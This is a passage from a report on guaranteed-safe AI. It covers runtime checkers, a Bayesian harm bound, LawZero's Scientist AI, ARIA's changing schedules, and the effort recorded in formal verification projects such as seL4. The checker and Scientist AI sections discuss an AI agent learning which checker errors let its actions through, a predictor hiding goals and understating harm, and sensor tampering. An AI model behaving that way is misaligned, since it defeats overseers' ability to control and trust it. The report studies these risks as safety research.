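These problems are still tiny. One set in the 2025 competition tested the stability of a simplified drone, with 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding violations in 12. Another set tested whether neural safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables held throughout a bounded region, and the tool proved six and refuted six. A small neural network trained to imitate the real equations represented the drone's physics, so the proofs do not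 cover errors in that imitation. A regional grid has thousands of variables, and its backup would have to be much simpler than the AI controller, or divisible into parts that engineers can verify separately.

Checking each action separately can miss harm, because a harmless-looking action can be one step in a harmful plan. The checker may therefore have to examine the plan or follow the effects for longer. Some activities also lack a safe fallback for when an action is blocked, such as declining to answer, which a chatbot can do. A surgical robot, for example, can't simply stop halfway through an operation.

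### Bounding the probability of harm without knowing the right model

Backups and shields depend on a world model that people trust. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a checker can guarantee when nobody knows which model is right. They prefer to check during operation because the set of possible inputs is astronomically large, while checking the safety of one particular answer is more likely to be manageable.

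Their checker starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers the others, which gives each theory a posterior probability. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action *x* causes harm. The main bound is:

P(harm | *x*, true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | *x*, theory *i*) among the theories *i* in *S*

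*S* is a set of plausible theories. When all theories are ranked from most to least probable, a theory belongs to *S* if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every step and for every action.

Suppose three theories describe how households will respond to a new electricity tariff. They began as equally likely, and their posterior probabilities are now 70%, 25% and 5%. Under these theories, the risk of a blackout is 0.1%, 2% and 30%, respectively. The probability-weighted average is about 2.1%. For 90% confidence, α must be below 0.033, so the third theory stays in *S* and the bound is 30%. With α at 0.1, the third theory drops out and the bound falls to 2%, but the guarantee holds with only about 70%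 confidence.

Raising the required confidence therefore makes the checker less useful, and this tradeoff gets worse as the list of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories, 90% confidence requires an α below one in ten million, and *S* may then include some very pessimistic theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten possible actions. Each action gave a reward that the agent had to learn to predict, but the game exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory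 allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit would have about a 93% chance of causing one.

The bound holds only if the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Choosing α requires a lower limit for that prior, and the checker must calculate the posterior probabilities exactly, which is infeasible for any rich set of theories. A neural network can estimate them quickly, but its errors then affect the guarantee, and an AI agent might learn which errors let its actions through. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with searching for cautious theories fast enough and turning a rule in ordinary language into something that can be given a probability.

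Harm also has to be detectable in the data. A theory in which blackouts occur and one in which the sensors record blackouts make the same predictions until something tampers with the sensors, so the data can't distinguish them before then. If α is small enough, *S* contains both theories, so the checker can at least reject the tampering as harmful.

A simpler version of the bound uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is no longer true once the controller's decisions affect the grid. The bound is also asymptotic, so it is guaranteed only after some number of observations. The theorem does not give that number, so an operator with five years of data could not tell whether that is enough.

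### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build a predictor that could fill this role, called Scientist AI. Its latest paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses the danger that the predictor might develop goals of its own and understate harm on purpose, which the 2024 bound does not account for.

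The design has two main safeguards against this. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so an article stating that a chemical is safe enters the data as "this author wrote that the chemical is safe". The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, instead of learning to write like the author. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The predictor learns only to approximate the posterior probabilities for a fixed set of data.

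A guardrail around the predictor compares the estimated probability of harm from an action with that from abstaining. It takes the difference between their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For example, if the risk of a blackout is 0.3% with the action and 0.1% with abstaining, the difference is about 1.1. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system gives no prediction and can switch to a safe fallback.

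The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm too often despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose a huge number of randomly initialised predictors were sorted into bands by how far they are from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

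Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which random errors rarely produce. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training favours predictors that cause harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem adds little to them, since the bound follows almost directly from the definitions. A network trained to model schemers might also pick up their habits indirectly, and the theorem handles that possibility by assuming that *C* is small. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is hard to test from outside and that a network could have beliefs that never appear in its output.

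The result covers only hidden goals within the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries or agents built on top of the predictor. Safety is also relative to the posterior, so the theorem does not protect against hazards that the data do not reveal. The accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. LawZero's plain-language summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

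### How the choice changes the schedule

Developers can verify a network only after training it, so the proof comes at the end of the schedule, and each retrained version needs a new one. If a proof takes six months and developers release a new model every four months, the verified model is already out of date when it goes into use. That may be acceptable for a small controller that rarely changes, and current tools can already verify some of those. Verifying a frontier model requires research advances whose timing nobody can predict, including a formal statement of what the network should never do.

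With runtime checks, teams can start on the world model, the specification and the backup immediately, and reuse that work for each new AI model. They can also finish one domain at a time. But most of the effort shifts to describing the domain accurately, which requires experts whose work AI can speed up only partly. Each check also has to fit between decisions. A ten-minute proof works for a controller that acts once an hour, but is too slow for one that must respond within seconds, unless the calculation has been done in advance through a shield or certificate.

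Scientist AI could reduce the modelling work, because the predictor learns its theories from data, but it adds other work. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not yet have an algorithm for it. Their main design also calls for training a new predictor, because an existing language model may already have absorbed human goals. Developers could set a date for finishing that training but not yet for the guarantee, because no formula gives the amount of data and computation needed to make the estimates reliable enough to approve an action.

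## Reading the schedules the programmes set themselves

Dalrymple has set dates for his plans twice, in 2023 for the Open Agency Architecture and from 2024 for ARIA's Safeguarded AI. Enough time has passed to compare those dates with events. Both schedules depended on how fast he expected AI to advance. AI has advanced faster than he assumed, while the agreements he was counting on have progressed slowly or not at all.

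### The Open Agency roadmap of 2023

The roadmap appears in an annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan, much of which Dalrymple wrote himself. The roadmap describes what would happen if every step went as quickly as possible.

| Stage | Planned date | What should happen | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic work and small proof-of-concept experiments | Researchers to take on a handful of short projects |
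| First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | AI companies take an interest and start projects in their own laboratories | Early results, and well-defined tasks that need a lot of computing power |
| Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | The laboratories formally agree to invest more in the plan together | Respected supporters inside the laboratories, a public manifesto with famous signatories, access to chief executives and a worked-out bargaining procedure |
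| International consortium | By 2029, with talks from 2024 | Companies and countries build the system together | The laboratories' commitments |

The last date is for founding the consortium, whose members would then have to build the world model, agree on the specification, train a policy and check it. Kolly and Segerie also expected that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. A consortium founded in 2029 could therefore hardly finish before 2030, and a world model that took several years to build would delay completion until well into the 2030s.

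Dalrymple chose 2029 so that people who want AI to advance quickly would not feel that the plan was slowing them down. That choice makes sense only if he expected that AI would be strong enough to carry out the plan by around the end of the decade.

Kolly and Segerie thought the plan could fail quickly if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, came sooner than expected, or if one major laboratory refused to join. In their view, the plan's AI modellers would themselves have to be close to AGI. The modellers would need more ability than it takes to write papers that a leading conference such as NeurIPS would accept, which was the level at which Kolly and Segerie thought AI could begin to improve itself. The modellers would therefore arrive only after AI could speed up its own development, and every laboratory would have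 to hold back while they worked. Kolly and Segerie thought an AI that assists with safety research would be much easier to build than the plan's world model, so they considered OpenAI's plan at the time, which relied on such assistants, possibly more realistic.

They were somewhat encouraged by progress in tools that verify neural networks, which could handle networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But they were unsure whether checks on trained agents, which then worked only in simple environments, could scale up within a few years.

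In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Segerie, divided the early work into nine smaller projects with near-term uses such as allocating research funds. One project would train a language model to turn a decision described in ordinary words into formal constraints. For example, if a town's residents vote on how to divide a fixed budget among proposals, the constraints are that no proposal gets a negative sum and the total stays within the budget. The group planned to have GPT-4 write many such examples and then train a weaker model on them. In the simplest version, a panel of experts would serve as the world model by writing down what they expected each decision to lead to.

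The projects show that in 2023, people who followed AI closely thought it would take a specially trained model to write the constraints of a budgeting problem in a formal language.

Turan and colleagues also acknowledged that formal modelling and verification might slow down any laboratory that adopted them. If every major laboratory accepted the delay, there would be more time for safety work. Otherwise, some might decide the delay was too long and take a riskier path.

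Segerie reviewed the plan's progress around the end of 2024 and judged its non-technical parts on track but its technical parts behind. By then, Dalrymple had joined ARIA as a programme director with a large budget. Segerie described this as a jump straight to the stage of laboratory commitments, leaving ARIA to catch up on the early research. That description is generous, because a government grant does not commit any AI laboratory to anything.

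The lack of prototypes worried Segerie most. One of the roadmap's first experiments was a toy version of *Super Mario* with a world model containing sets of probability distributions. The same method would then be applied to a smart electricity grid. Segerie knew of no public version of the toy game. He argued that someone should have built it by then if it was easy, and that people ought to know if it was hard. A researcher who had studied the underlying theory with Vanessa Kosoy, one of its founders, replied that neither of them could tell what the project was supposed to be. So at least one item planned for 2023 was too vague for anyone to finish. ARIA later invited proposals for small, self-contained prototypes, working up to environments such as Atari games.

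Segerie still thought this was the only plan that could produce a very powerful AI able to end the period of acute danger, but he expected it would probably not be ready in time. He also found international coordination a bigger obstacle than he had thought. He called the review an informal, personal opinion, but it deserves some weight because he had helped to explain and promote the plan.

### The horizons in ARIA's first thesis

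Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA, published in February 2024, covered three timescales. By the end of the programme, which ARIA has set for the end of 2027, he wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He thought ARIA's research could open up new ways to make and govern AI safely in three to ten years, between 2027 and 2034. He also hoped to convince researchers worldwide that AI systems with quantitative guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI in less than fifteen years, before 2039.

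Dalrymple wanted the fifteen-year period to be short enough for rival powers to agree to wait, and he used a simple game-theory model to argue that they might. The period therefore works as a schedule only if they agree, and it is not a forecast of how long the world has.

For the nearer work, he assumed that general-purpose models would need a lot of specialist adaptation before they could write world models, search for proofs or act as controllers that are easy to verify. Under the plan, one machine-learning team would do this adaptation. ARIA (2025) first offered a total of £1m to up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Applications for that phase closed on 30 April 2025. The competition for a single £18m grant would open on 25 June and close on 1 October. ARIA planned for the winner to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

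The machine-learning team would therefore have started about a year and a half into a three-and-a-half-year programme. That timetable made sense if the models companies released in 2026 and 2027 would still be too weak to do the work without such a team.

### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. He said that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He had seen the same pattern for four or five models in a row in measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests the length of software tasks that AI can complete. He now expected ordinary commercial development to produce many of the abilities that the £18m team would have developed, and to do so soon.

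He told Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably reject every applicant. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and ARIA's chief executive approved the idea on a call soon afterwards. Stopping then cost little, because ARIA had budgeted only £1m for the proposals.

Dalrymple's reasoning is strongest for the work of writing models and finding proofs, since AI companies already train their systems on code and mathematics. It is less convincing for building controllers that are easy to verify. A company that sells a general-purpose model has little reason to make it small enough for a verification tool to handle. That work was part of the cancelled team's job.

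In May 2026 Ammann published a successor to Dalrymple's thesis. She writes that the £18m, about 30% of the programme's £59m, went into a larger and faster effort on tooling, the software in which people and AI systems write models and check proofs. The money was originally meant for adapting AI models to the tools, but it now pays for tools designed to suit AI models.

Existing proof software was designed for people working on text files. The new system would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects that many AI agents could search and change at once. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the system would merge the results. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and would not have to recheck everything after each new fact. On the electricity grid, for instance, a hundred agents could look for a barrier certificate at the same time. If a candidate failed,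 the system would keep the counterexample so that other agents could avoid the same mistake. Other tools would help people inspect specifications and assumptions.

Dalrymple hoped that the toolkit would also improve the AI models. He told ARIA that AI companies need hard new tasks for training, and that a proof-checker is harder to trick than a set of tests. If companies trained their next models on the open-source tools, those models would be better at using them. That could shorten the schedule without costing ARIA anything, but it depends on companies that have not committed to it.

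ARIA changed the applications next. In the first thesis, two to four teams would have built gatekeepers for physical systems such as power grids. In 2026 ARIA cancelled the main funding call for this work and moved its focus to cybersecurity, although it let the existing preparatory projects finish. On its page for Dalrymple's programme, ARIA says fast progress had disproved its assumption that high-risk AI with both peaceful and harmful uses might not become openly available. The gatekeeper was meant to be a much safer way to use powerful AI than an ordinary chat service, but if anyone can already get such AI through a chat service, the gatekeeper has to attract customers who could easily do without it.

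Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director before the new thesis appeared, and Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. ARIA presents the move as Dalrymple's own decision. The change of director did not affect the tooling teams' contracts, funding or aims.

Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than Dalrymple expected when he wrote the first thesis, and because an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, which is useful even without that consensus.

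The loss of the consensus matters more for the schedule than faster AI does. Faster AI shortens the time available, but it also brings better tools for writing models and proofs. Without an agreement, the leading developers have no obligation to wait while others build the guarantees, so the fifteen-year horizon loses its main support. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie hoped that governments would accept a shared project like the Open Agency Architecture more readily than a slowdown. ARIA, which the British government funds, had hoped to encourage this kind of cooperation but no longer plans on it.

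Ammann's outlook is more cautious than that of the earlier schedules. She writes that AI is advancing at a substantial but uncertain rate, and that the programme will regularly revise what counts as an ambitious goal. As evidence of progress, she cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics programs without human help, a task estimated to take a human engineer two to seventeen weeks. She also leaves open whether the leading models will stay reasonably controllable through 2030, which partly determines how much they can help.

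### What has happened since

The first cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, Blue Teams, which build and verify security-critical software, could receive £2.5m to £3.5m each, and a Red Team that attacks the results could receive £2m to £3m.

ARIA's overview of Dalrymple's former programme describes eight funded cybersecurity projects, but on its funding page ARIA still plans to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". ARIA has probably chosen the teams but not updated the funding page. If all eight projects received sums within the advertised ranges, the awards would total between £16m and £28m.

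ARIA has since opened a rolling call for more Blue Teams, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central Red Team will attack each system they verify. A team that applies by that deadline will have at most fourteen months before the programme ends, enough for no more than seven full cycles.

At the time of the pivot, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for many of these connections. A verified firewall could stop an attacker from reaching a grid's control system, but it would not show that the controller itself keeps the power on, which was the aim of the original demonstration.

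Some of the earlier work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and picked the most promising uses for a gatekeeper. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful preparation but still several steps from a certified controller in everyday use.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eleven theory projects as active and seven as closed. One of the closed projects was led by Kosoy, whose field supplied the Open Agency Architecture's treatment of uncertainty. A closed project may have finished or stopped early, so the list does not show how much of the theory is ready. All this work is meant to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines the languages for models, specifications and proofs.

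The programme still ends in 2027, but the work it plans to finish by then has changed. The first plan was for a gatekeeper in one physical domain, but the current funding goes mainly to verified software components, which need much smaller world models. Meeting the 2027 date would therefore be weak evidence of how long the original target takes. ARIA still mentions grid balancing as a possible demonstration, and Ammann leaves open another call for applications in 2027. A team funded through such a call would have months at most before the programme ended, so a certified grid controller in everyday use now looks unlikely before 2028. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

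### Programmes that set conditions instead of dates

Progress on Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts and on LawZero's Scientist AI is easier to measure against conditions than against a calendar.

The contracts still need a formal framework for compliant hardware, and Scientist AI still needs its algorithm for separating claims from facts. Researchers could solve either problem next month or not for a decade. Outsiders can check whether a problem has been solved, but without a target date they can't tell whether the work is late.

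## Pricing the proof work from finished projects

Finished verification projects are a better guide to how much labour a proof takes than a target date or a list of open problems, because several teams counted the person-years they spent. Some of the work guaranteed-safe AI needs is similar, namely writing correct software to run a gatekeeper and producing long machine-checked arguments that a design meets its specification. People wrote the finished proofs before AI could help much, so the records show roughly how much labour the work takes without AI help.

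### Five machine-checked proofs

The best-documented project is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. A mistake in a microkernel can undermine every other program on the machine. A team in Sydney proved that seL4's C code meets a formal specification of its behavior. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof and its costs in detail.

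CompCert, a project led by Xavier Leroy, is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. Flyspeck was a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The Liquid Tensor Experiment began when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project, verified two systems that run across several computers, one that keeps copies of a service in sync and one that stores data.

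| Project | Size of the thing proved | Size of the proof | Effort | Calendar time | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, of which the first proof covered 7,500 | 165,000 handwritten lines | 20.5 person-years, including 9 on general tools | April 2005 to July 2009 | At first the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, caches and hardware; a later proof removed the compiler |
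| CompCert | A compiler of about 6,000 lines | About 32,000 lines | About 3 person-years | Main results published from 2006 to 2009 | At first the parser, the assembler and the linker |
| Flyspeck | About 300 pages of mathematics, plus large computer calculations | Possibly the longest verification of its time | About 20 person-years, by Hales's advance estimate | January 2003 to August 2014 | That people correctly carried one result from one proof assistant to another |
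| Liquid Tensor Experiment | One theorem and the theory behind it | Tens of thousands of lines | Contributors' time, not totalled | December 2020 to July 2022 | That the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean |
| IronFleet | About 5,100 lines of code | About 39,000 lines | About 3.7 person-years | Published in 2015 | The verification tool, the compiler and the operating system |

Leroy and the IronFleet team published their own effort figures. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998, estimated the effort for Flyspeck before most of the work began, so his figure is weaker evidence. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2015), the project's official account, suggests that Flyspeck may have set the record for lines of code in a verification project.

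Flyspeck also shows how much preparation a formal proof can need. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), Hales's team had substantially rewritten the written proof for formalisation, so that it relied on mathematics already in the proof assistant HOL Light. At the time, the work was spread over three proof assistants, and the project hoped to bring everything into one, but the finished proof still used two.

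The seL4 team produced about 8,000 lines of proof per person-year, counting the time spent on tools. The CompCert and IronFleet teams each produced nearly 11,000. These rates are surprisingly close for three teams that used different tools, although a line in one proof language can do more than a line in another.

The assumptions in the last column matter in practice. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested several C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found errors in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert, whose middle stages are proved correct. They did find errors in the parts of CompCert that have no proof.

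### Where seL4's person-years went

Published figures for seL4 range from 6 to 25 person-years, and they measure different things. NICTA (2010), the research institute where the team worked, gave a total of 25, including 12 for verifying the kernel and 10 for formal frameworks. Klein and colleagues later counted 22.7, with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel and 20.5 for proving it correct. The 20.5 included about 9 for general tools and libraries, half a person-year for the formal models and 11 for the proofs about seL4 itself. The figure of 6 is an estimate for repeating the work on a similar kernel.

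Reported sizes of the seL4 proof also vary. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that maintains seL4, describes 200,000 lines of handwritten proof. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, puts the handwritten part at 165,000 lines in his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) and says that software generated the rest.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each operation does, without saying how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and software generated it from a prototype written in Haskell. The C code is what runs on real machines. The team spent 8 person-years proving that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and just under 3 proving that the C code does only what the executable one allows. Together, these proofs show that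 the C code obeys the abstract specification.

About 80% of the effort on the 8-person-year step went into invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every operation. For example, every stored memory address must point to a valid object. The kernel must preserve all its invariants whatever a program asks it to do, so an operation that sends a message must not break a condition needed for memory management. Invariants also dominated the work when a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to verify a version of Unix in the 1970s.

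NICTA reported about 460 bugs, split almost evenly between the C code, the design and the specification. Of the 160 in the C code, students and developers had found 16 by using the kernel before verification began in earnest, and the verification team found the other 144 through the proof. The effort figure therefore includes a lot of debugging. About 150 of the bugs were in the specification. Experts had written it for a small system that their own colleagues were designing, and they still made mistakes that they found only when they attempted a proof.

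### The first proof and the next one

Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar verification of a new kernel using the same methods would take 6 person-years. Writing the kernel would bring the total to about 8, twice the 4 person-years that a standard cost model estimates for an ordinary kernel of that size with no proof. Their cost per line would fall from $362 to $127. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of about $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of a common security certification, which requires less proof.

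The estimate of 6 person-years for a repeat of seL4 comes from the team with the most experience of the method, and it assumes that the tools already exist. A new team would have to learn those tools, and a team in an unfamiliar field might have to build its own. For example, a gatekeeper for a power grid would need libraries for reasoning about differential equations and probabilities, which the seL4 team never needed. The 11 or even 20 person-years that seL4 took are probably a better guide to the first gatekeeper.

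Later proofs about seL4 took much less work because they built on the earlier ones. The proof of integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission, took about 7 person-months. The team proved integrity for the abstract specification and used the existing proofs to extend the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues think a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long. The proof of confidentiality, which means that no program can learn what it should not know, took about 41 person-months. Nearly half of that went into removing random-looking choices from the abstract specification and repairing the older proofs. Proving that the machine code matches the C code took another 2 person-years, spread over 20 months.

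Better programming languages can also reduce the work of proof. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), Klein, Andronick and colleagues from the seL4 team describe Cogent, a language whose compiler writes a proof that its output matches the source program. People can then reason about short, simple functions and leave the details of memory to the compiler. The team used Cogent for a file system, the software that organises files on a disk. The proof took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of code, compared with 1.65 for seL4.

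Those figures suggest a saving of more than half, but Klein and colleagues claim only a third to a half, because they had verified just two of the file system's main operations. Cogent also has no loops or recursion, so programmers have to write any code that needs them in C and verify it separately.

These rates give a rough estimate of the proof work for a gatekeeper's software. Suppose a grid's gatekeeper has 5,000 lines of code that read the sensors, check certificates and switch to the backup controller. At seL4's rate, the proof would take about 83 person-months, or seven person-years. At Cogent's rate, it would take about three person-years. Four experienced people could finish in between nine months and two years. This estimate covers only the gatekeeper's code, not the model of the grid.

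### How the effort grows with size

People often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code, but Heiser argues in the microkerneldude post that this ratio is meaningless because it ignores how much each proof establishes. The ratio is about 19 for seL4 and 5 for Ironclad, a set of secure applications from Microsoft. If he is right, that difference doesn't show that proof now takes about a quarter of the effort.

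He uses a sorting program as an example. A weak specification could require only a list of the right length in ascending order, but a program that ignored the numbers in its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet it. A stronger specification could also require every number in the output to occur in the input, but then the program could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification has to require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input. The same code can meet all three specifications, but the proof gets longer each time.

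The size of the specification is therefore a better starting point, and researchers have used seL4's records to study how it relates to effort. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, found a roughly linear relationship between the size of the specification for each kernel operation and the size of its code. *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014) examined nine projects connected with seL4 and found that effort in person-weeks also grows linearly with proof length.

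However, proof length grows much faster than the length of the specification. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results) with about 215,000 lines of proof, drawn from four groups of seL4 proofs and two groups from a public archive. Proof length grew with the square of the statement's size. A plausible explanation is that each operation must be checked against each invariant, so a system with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 combinations to check, and one with 20 of each has 400.

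They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. This count can exaggerate how hard the statement is to prove. For example, "either the grid has a blackout or it doesn't" depends on the definition of a blackout, which may be very long, but the proof never uses that definition. They therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out definitions that the proof doesn't use. The curves accounted for 73% to 94% of the variation in proof length with the idealised size, compared with 15% to 85% with the raw count.

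Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives the fitted curves, which make it possible to work out a tenfold increase. For the proof of seL4's main invariants, if *s* is the idealised size of a statement:

lines of proof ≈ 0.0433*s*² − 4.4*s* + 100

The main theorem in this group has a size of 949. The curve predicts about 34,900 lines of proof for it, and the real proof has 32,214. At ten times the size, the curve predicts about 3.9 million lines, or 110 times its prediction for the original size. The curve for the proof that connects the abstract and executable specifications gives a factor of about 93 for the same increase. A system with a specification ten times as large would therefore need about a hundred times as much proof.

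If effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, verifying a program of roughly 87,000 lines would take about 1,100 person-years, based on the 11 spent on seL4, or 600, based on the estimate of 6 for a repeat. A hundred trained people would need six to eleven years, even if they could divide the work perfectly. A program of that size is still small by the standards of modern software.

The tenfold figure is very uncertain. The calculation goes far beyond the data, in which the largest main theorem has an idealised size of 1,746. The curves also differ greatly between proofs. The main theorem about access control in seL4 has a larger idealised size than the one about invariants (1,083 compared with 949), but its proof took only 8,116 lines because it could use the invariants already proved. A broader study of the public archive found a good quadratic fit for only about 50 of 200 entries,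 although software verification was well represented among those.

The curves are also hard to use for forecasting, because nobody can calculate the idealised size until the proof is finished. That size depends on which definitions the proof uses. Matichuk adds that no formula can work for every problem, since a short statement can be extremely hard to prove. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Verifying that it never finds one would be at least as hard as proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

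Dividing a system into independent parts could avoid most of the growth. If a program ten times the size of seL4 consisted of ten separate parts, each as complex as seL4, the estimate would drop from 1,100 person-years to 110, or from 600 to 60. Heiser notes that the parts would need some additional specification and a proof that they work correctly together. He doubts that dividing seL4 this way would have helped, since almost everything in it is connected.

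Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* proposes a way to get assurance for systems of about a million lines of code. A verified kernel can isolate the parts of a system from each other, so engineers need detailed proofs only for the critical parts. Klein's team later used this approach on an unmanned helicopter, where attackers who controlled one isolated part could not disrupt the rest.

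A grid might be divisible in the same way. If engineers can prove each region safe for any power flow that its neighbours are allowed to send, ten regions need roughly ten times as much proof work as one, plus the proof about their connections. If a fault anywhere can change conditions everywhere, the work will grow faster than the number of regions. An estimate for a national gatekeeper therefore depends on which case applies, and engineers may find out only after starting.

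Tools that find many proof steps automatically could lower the whole curve. IronFleet and Ironclad used one such tool, Dafny. In Heiser's rough comparison, automated tools needed about a fifth as much proof as manual ones for a specification of the same size. He warns that the comparison rests on very few systems and that automated tools could handle only simpler specifications.

### The cost of changing a verified system

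The proof holds for one version of the system, so every change requires work on it. Klein and colleagues describe four changes to seL4 whose costs varied widely:

- Small local improvements took about a day to write and two or three days to verify.
- A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a quarter of a person-month to verify.
- Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. This was about a third of the time the team had already spent on verification.
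- A new kind of single-use permission changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The last change took a lot of work because the kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under strict conditions. It created and deleted the new permissions while programs exchanged messages, so the team had to prove that those conditions held in many new places. Some of the conditions did not hold there, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

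The amount of new code is therefore a poor guide to how much proof work a change needs. On a grid, replacing one battery with a larger one of the same type might only change a number in the model. But if many proofs assumed that power flows only towards the customer, engineers would have to redo them all to let parked electric cars feed power back into the network, even if the controller's code hardly changed.

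Developers may also put off improvements to avoid this work. The fastest unverified version of seL4's message-passing code took 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason the faster version could not be verified, but the code kept changing and each new proof brought a smaller benefit. An operator with a verified gatekeeper would also have to choose between verifying a faster checker and keeping the slower one whenever a faster one became available.

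Maintenance also continues for as long as people use the system. The seL4 proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014, and by 2017 the proofs alone exceeded 600,000, partly because the team kept adding new properties and support for new hardware. Verification saves some maintenance work, because a verified kernel no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs. But a gatekeeper needs people who understand its proofs the whole time it is in use, and a programme that budgets only for the first proof will run short of them.

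### What the finished projects cannot price

Projects that succeeded give too favourable a picture. In 5 person-years, the UCLA team completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs about the code. A later German project, Verisoft-XT, tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine. It eventually gave up and demonstrated the techniques on a small, idealised version. Neither project has a final cost, so neither can appear in a table like the one above. Cost estimates for a new kind of proof should allow for the possibility that it will never be finished.

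All five projects in the table also had an unusually clear target. The abstract specification of seL4 took about 4 person-months, less than 2% of the effort on the correctness proof. The people writing it could ask the kernel's designers what an operation was supposed to do, and if nobody had decided, the designers could choose. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Kepler conjecture long before Flyspeck began. The Liquid Tensor Experiment needed more care with its definitions, but they described mathematical objects, which are exactly what people define them to be.

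Engineers have to measure how a power grid's equipment behaves, because those facts can't be settled by definition. Operators, regulators and customers also have to agree on what counts as harm, and a better proof tool doesn't shorten either task.

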